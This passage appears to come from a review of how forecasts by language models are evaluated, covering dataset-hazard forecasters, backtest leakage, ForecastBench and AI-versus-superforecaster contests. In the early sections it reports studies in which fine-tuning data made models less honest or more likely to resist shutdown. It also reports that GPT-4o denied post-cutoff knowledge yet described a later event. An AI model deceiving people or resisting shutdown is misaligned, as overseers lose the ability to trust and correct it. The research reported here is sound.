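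### How much comes from inspecting the data?

A forecast that always gives each failure its rate in the training cases has a mean squared residual of 0.153, without using any information about the dataset or the model. Against this baseline, the decomposed forecaster's skill is 12%, compared with 23% against the overall base rate and 46% against a constant 50%.

The AUC of 0.713 for these rates is also misleading. It is well above 0.5 because many pairs compare a common failure with a rare one. The rates are the same for every dataset, so they cannot tell a developer which dataset is more likely to cause deception, for example. When Chen and colleagues calculated AUC separately within each failure mode, the rates scored exactly 0.5 and the decomposed forecaster about 0.79. Inspecting the data therefore provides information about which datasets are dangerous.

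The forecaster has much less information about how models differ. Three of its four numbers are the same for every target model, and the fourth has little effect. Chen and colleagues accept that it mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. Its success on stronger models suggests data that corrupts weak models also tends to corrupt stronger ones, but it doesn't suggest that the forecaster can predict which models will resist corruption.

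Chen and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.03 for the AUC of 0.801, but they calculated it as if cases from the same training run were independent. They also repeated the experiment with 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold out, and the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, always well above 0.5. That range is a better guide to how much the AUC depends on the particular systems tested.

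One flaw in the labels was harmless. A dataset of health questions was in the test set and had also helped to set the threshold for a "yes". Removing it from the threshold calculation changed eight outcomes from "no" to "yes" and worsened the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.140. The extra "yes" cases also made the outcomes harder to predict, which raised the base-rate forecast's score from 0.173 to 0.183, so skill relative to that forecast rose slightly.

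### Ordinary data and unexpected failures

The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that inspecting a dataset of 1,000 examples helps predict which of 16 known failures will become more common on a multiple-choice test. All five held-out models were weaker than the leading models that tried to predict their behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether a forecaster can predict the behavior of a more capable model. It also covers only training on example answers, not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

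Most of the harmful data was written or mixed in on purpose, but Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from unaltered UltraChat data. This reduced the share of bad answers on all four models tested, but by less than 0.3 percentage points on three of them. For GPT-4.1, deleting the same number of examples at random worked better. In longer, open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering showed no clear benefit over leaving the data alone.

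A forecaster of this kind also needs someone to name the failure in advance. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, mention a real case in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a problem discovered only after release. Chen and colleagues suggest that their measure of broad harm could give warning of failures nobody has thought to test for, but they haven't tried this. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes looking for unintended effects by feeding a summary of the data into the untrained model's internal calculations. Outsiders can't do this with a model such as GPT-4.1, because they don't have access to its internals.

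Ye and colleagues also tested how well people and AI models can predict the effects of data that looks ordinary. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers examples from various datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. About 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right more often than the researchers were. When only the behaviour that each dataset was chosen to produce counts as correct, random guesses are right 12.5% of the time, the researchers 21% and Sol 57%. Sol therefore has some ability to predict these effects, but for 20% of the full collection of 6,575 datasets, none of the three AI models used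 as auditors picked the intended behaviour from the list of eight.

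## Live contests between language models, people and a constant 50%

It is hard to test a language model on cases it hasn't seen, because its training data covers much of the public web and an outsider can't easily check whether that data includes the result of a past election or court case. Questions about the future avoid this problem, because no training data can contain an outcome that nobody knows yet. They are the strictest out-of-sample test, but the researcher has to wait weeks or years for the outcomes. Many researchers therefore use backtests, in which they ask a model to forecast past events as if it were answering at an earlier date.

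### Why past events are a weaker test

A backtest can reveal the answer to a question even when the answer was not in the model's training data. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given the test date of 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published backtest, and at least 10% in another, had answers that followed from the date of the test.

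Questions written after the event have a similar problem. One set, made from news articles, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the questions in that set right.

Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers try to limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. With this limit on, Paleka and colleagues searched for the Nobel Peace Prize winner Nihon Hidankyo and got a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned the prize, which was announced that October. The order of the results can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 puts the city's Institute of Virology near the top, although few people outside the field had heard of it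 then.

A model's stated training cutoff isn't fully reliable either. One version of GPT-4o normally denied knowing about anything after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on November 15. (They can't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible meeting in October.)

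*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) examined 2,769 yes-or-no forecasts by three language models and found substantial leakage with both ordinary prompts and unfiltered web search.

### How a faint memory changes the score

Even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's squared residual. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a leak-free forecast $p$ a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome $y$. The new residual is $(1-w)(p-y)$, so the squared residual is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$. With $w = 0.5$, the forecast moves halfway to the outcome and its squared residual falls by three quarters.

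The effect is easy to see for a model that knows nothing and would honestly say 50% every time:

| Pull towards the outcome | Forecast if the event happened | Forecast if it didn't | Mean squared residual | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 55% | 45% | 0.2025 | 1 |
| 30% | 65% | 35% | 0.1225 | 1 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 1 |

Even the smallest pull raises the AUC to 1, because every event that happened then has a higher forecast than every event that didn't. In practice a leak would reach only some questions. If it reached one in five, with a pull of 50%, this model with no skill would have a mean squared residual of about 0.21 and an AUC of 0.68. Anyone comparing those figures with the constant 50% forecast's 0.25 and 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the model had skill.

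The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could have leaked. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much better the model did than the human crowd in each. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half and so failed the check. Zhang and Stadie explain that a model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones, when its knowledge is out of date.

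They also prove that no amount of backtest data can separate this legitimate advantage from leakage without outside information, such as a second model known to be clean. They don't dismiss backtests, though. When they looked for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff, which legitimate knowledge shouldn't produce, they found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison.

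### GPT-4 on 23 questions

In an early live test, Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 human participants. They used the tournament's 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 couldn't search the web, but it received the background information Metaculus gives its users. It made one forecast per question, and they compared each forecast with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

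| Forecaster | Mean squared residual | Standard deviation | Leaned the right way | p-value against 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 16 of 23 | 0.23 |
| Median of the human crowd | 0.07 | 0.08 | 22 of 23 | below 0.001 |

The human crowd was clearly better than both GPT-4 and a constant 50%. GPT-4 scored better than a constant 50%, but not significantly, and Schoenegger and Park say it failed to outperform a "no-information baseline".

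That result is easy to misread as evidence that GPT-4 knew nothing about the future. A test with 23 questions could easily have missed a modest amount of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of size $\delta$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

questions, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the squared residuals. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $s = 0.18$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 102 questions, more than four times as many as there were. With 23 questions, the test would detect a true improvement of 0.05 only about a quarter of the time.

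A 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's long-run score runs from about 0.12 to 0.28. The lower end would be a skill of about 50% against a constant 50%, and the upper end would be worse than the constant forecast. The crowd passed the same test easily because its improvement over the constant forecast was more than three times GPT-4's and its scores varied less.

A constant 50% was also a weak baseline. About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to "no", so a forecaster who always said 30% would score 0.21 on average, almost the same as GPT-4. GPT-4 also had help on some questions, where it was shown the crowd's median forecast. Its accuracy on those questions didn't differ significantly from its accuracy on the rest, but with so few questions, this comparison is even weaker than the main one.

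### ForecastBench

A benchmark that could detect smaller differences needed many more questions and a steady supply of new ones. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) releases a new set every two weeks and accepts forecasts only on questions that nobody can answer yet. A program generates half of the current questions, called "dataset questions", from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. The other half, called "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One of these is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

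In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues give 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast, as the score of an uninformed forecaster. They also fill in 50% whenever a model fails to answer a dataset question.

In July 2024 they asked two groups to forecast 200 of the questions: 500 members of the public, and 39 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

| Forecaster, July 2024 | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
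|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Median member of the public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Only the figures for dataset questions can be compared directly with 0.25. Many of the market questions hadn't resolved, so Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on them by squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. If the crowd says 90%, a constant 50% forecast gets 0.16 instead of 0.25, and a forecaster who agrees with the crowd gets 0, however uncertain the event is. This scoring removes noise that no forecast could eliminate, but rewards agreement with the crowd whether or not the crowd is right.

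### Adjusting for difficulty

Later models and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their average scores weren't comparable. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, introduced a difficulty-adjusted score. For market questions, it subtracts the squared residual of the market price from the forecaster's own. Suppose the market price is 90%, a forecaster gives 80%, and the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's squared residual is a poor 0.64, but the market's is 0.81, so the adjusted score is -0.17, which is very good. Dataset questions have no market, so the score uses an estimate of each question's difficulty based on how well other forecasters did on it. Adding back the average difficulty returns the scores to roughly the usual scale.

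On this scale, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best language model, scored 0.101. A constant 50% scores 0.25 and a perfect forecast scores 0. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the superforecasters achieved 68% of that possible improvement and GPT-4.5 achieved 60%. The median member of the public had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year.

The comparison between 68% and 60% depends heavily on the adjustment, because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common and are linked only through a chain of comparisons with other models. Bastani and colleagues also drew a straight line through the best models' scores and found that it would reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

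### The Brier Index and an objection from readers

In 2026 ForecastBench switched to the Brier Index of Kučinskas and colleagues, which is 1 minus the square root of the mean squared residual. The superforecasters' score, which was 0.086 by then, became 70.6%, and the best language models' score of 0.103 became 67.9%.

The index stretches differences between good forecasters and compresses differences between weak ones. Lowering the mean squared residual from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the index from 77.6% to 80%, but lowering it from 0.25 to 0.24 raises the index only from 50% to 51%. A forecaster with real skill can therefore score just above 50%. For example, a calibrated forecaster who says only 60% or 40% and has an AUC of 0.60 scores 51%.

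The first version of the announcement called the index a proper score, like the Brier score it comes from. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, whether that was true. For a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. This isn't a proper score, because forecasters can expect to score better by giving probabilities more extreme than they believe.

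The reader was right, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in March 2026. They had assumed that rescaling the scores without changing their order would preserve the incentive for honesty, but the square root isn't linear, so the average of the square roots isn't the square root of the average. They also showed that the problem nearly disappears when the index covers many questions. For ten independent events with a 70% chance each, the forecast with the best expected score is about 72%. ForecastBench takes the square root only once, after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the correction didn't change the ranking.

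### When the forecaster can see a market price

A constant 50% is a weak baseline for a forecaster who can see other people's forecasts. ForecastBench's prompts can include the market price on the day the question set was made, which is already a good forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions and was typically within half a percentage point of it. Its high score on those questions therefore gave them little evidence of its own forecasting ability.

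Paleka and colleagues had suggested that benchmarks should measure a model's edge over the human crowd. Dominus applied this idea in *The Copier Line* (August 2026) to 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's resolved market questions. A forecaster who submitted every price from the prompts unchanged would have a Brier Index of 70.93%.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions | Equivalent mean squared residual | Skill against 50% |
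|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0% |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5% | 0.235 | 6% |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1% | 0.102 | 59% |
| Copies the price in the prompt | 70.9% | 0.085 | 66% |
| Median superforecaster | 75.6% | 0.060 | 76% |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6% | 0.055 | 78% |

Copying the price alone gives a skill of 66% against a constant 50%. The baseline models had lower skill than that when they were given the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts less accurate on average.

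Their figures, including the low 51.5% without the price, are medians over many runs of models with simple prompts and no web search. Such models have no information about events since their training. The market price reflects that news as well as the traders' judgement, so the gain from seeing it comes from both. Systems that can search for news could do much better without seeing a price.

Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, only the superforecasters and the system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, did significantly better. About two entries would be expected to do so by luck alone. However, these two were already at the centre of a public argument about who was best, so Dominus didn't pick them out by searching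 through the results.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as doing worse than the price they were shown, but the test compared them with a later price. ForecastBench measures difficulty by the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days after the price in the prompt, and the later price is more accurate (a mean squared residual of 0.077 against 0.084). A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore do slightly worse than the later price, and some of the 442 may have done little more than that. On the published leaderboard, which has fewer entries, 204 of 273 did no better than copying the older price would have.

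A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters who see the same news will often agree. The superforecasters could also see the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If the market price is 2% and is right, a forecaster can gain almost nothing over the market and can lose a lot by forecasting 20%. The average entry came closest to the market, or did best against it, on questions priced near 50%. An entry's edge therefore depends on which questions it answered, although Dominus found that this made almost no difference to the superforecasters' result.

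The published index can also change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August because market questions had become harder on average, and ForecastBench adds the average difficulty back to everyone's score. The adjustment also changes the score of a constant 50% forecast. On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, the market had a mean squared residual of 0.100, compared with 0.077 over all market questions. A forecast of 50% on all 57 would therefore get an adjusted score of 0.227 instead of the unadjusted 0.25, and a Brier Index of 52.4%.

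### Have language models caught up with superforecasters?

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3% to 75.8%. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the result. By the end of June, a newer system had overtaken the superforecasters. The harder questions lowered everyone's index but can't explain the change in ranking.

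In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system overall, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several language models and has another model combine their reasoning. A test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

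Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one, which was also true when GPT-4 was compared with the constant 50% in 2023. The institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and warned that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objected that the institute was comparing improving language models with people's two-year-old forecasts, which they had made largely alone and hardly updated. The objection about timing is right, but the one about how people worked is somewhat overstated, because Karger and colleagues let the superforecasters see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. The exercise was still much smaller than Good Judgment's usual work, with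 about eight forecasters per question instead of sixteen or more.

Good Judgment also complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were just repeating market prices. It pointed to a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did no better than the market and wrote in its explanations that it had relied heavily on market data. The test was a backtest, though it had some protection against leakage. The company said superforecasters had beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates. One such success is very weak evidence, because by the midpoint rule a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% on average only if the true chance is above 96%, and the superforecasters' squared residual was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

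Metaculus has a more recent comparison, because its professional forecasters compete against AI systems every season on the same new questions. The score is the average, over all questions, of 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The last column below converts the score back into a ratio.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | AI team's probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
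|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the average forecast of a team of ten people with that of a team of the ten best AI systems. The latest gap between them had a p-value of 0.935, so the two teams were nearly tied. In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 AI systems scored -12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten, so the near-tie applies only to the strongest systems.

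AI systems were doing even better in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

First place in a contest is weaker evidence of skill than an average over a team, because taking risks can be a good way to win. Suppose many questions depend on one election that could go either way. An honest forecaster says 50% on all of them and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5, which is twice as bad. But if several gamblers enter and choose different sides, one of them will beat the honest forecaster. Paleka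 and colleagues mention a contest winner who admitted choosing answers to improve the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

Opinion has nevertheless shifted quickly. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best people were still slightly ahead and would lose their lead in about six months. By November, the same blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that AI forecasters already equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. The contests since the summer support a tie between the best people and the best AI systems better than a clear AI lead.

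Alexander considers it an open question how well this success will carry over to other kinds of forecasting, such as conditional questions. One such question is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions are harder both to answer and to score. If the Democrats lose, a forecast conditional on their victory can't be compared with an outcome, so it has no residual.
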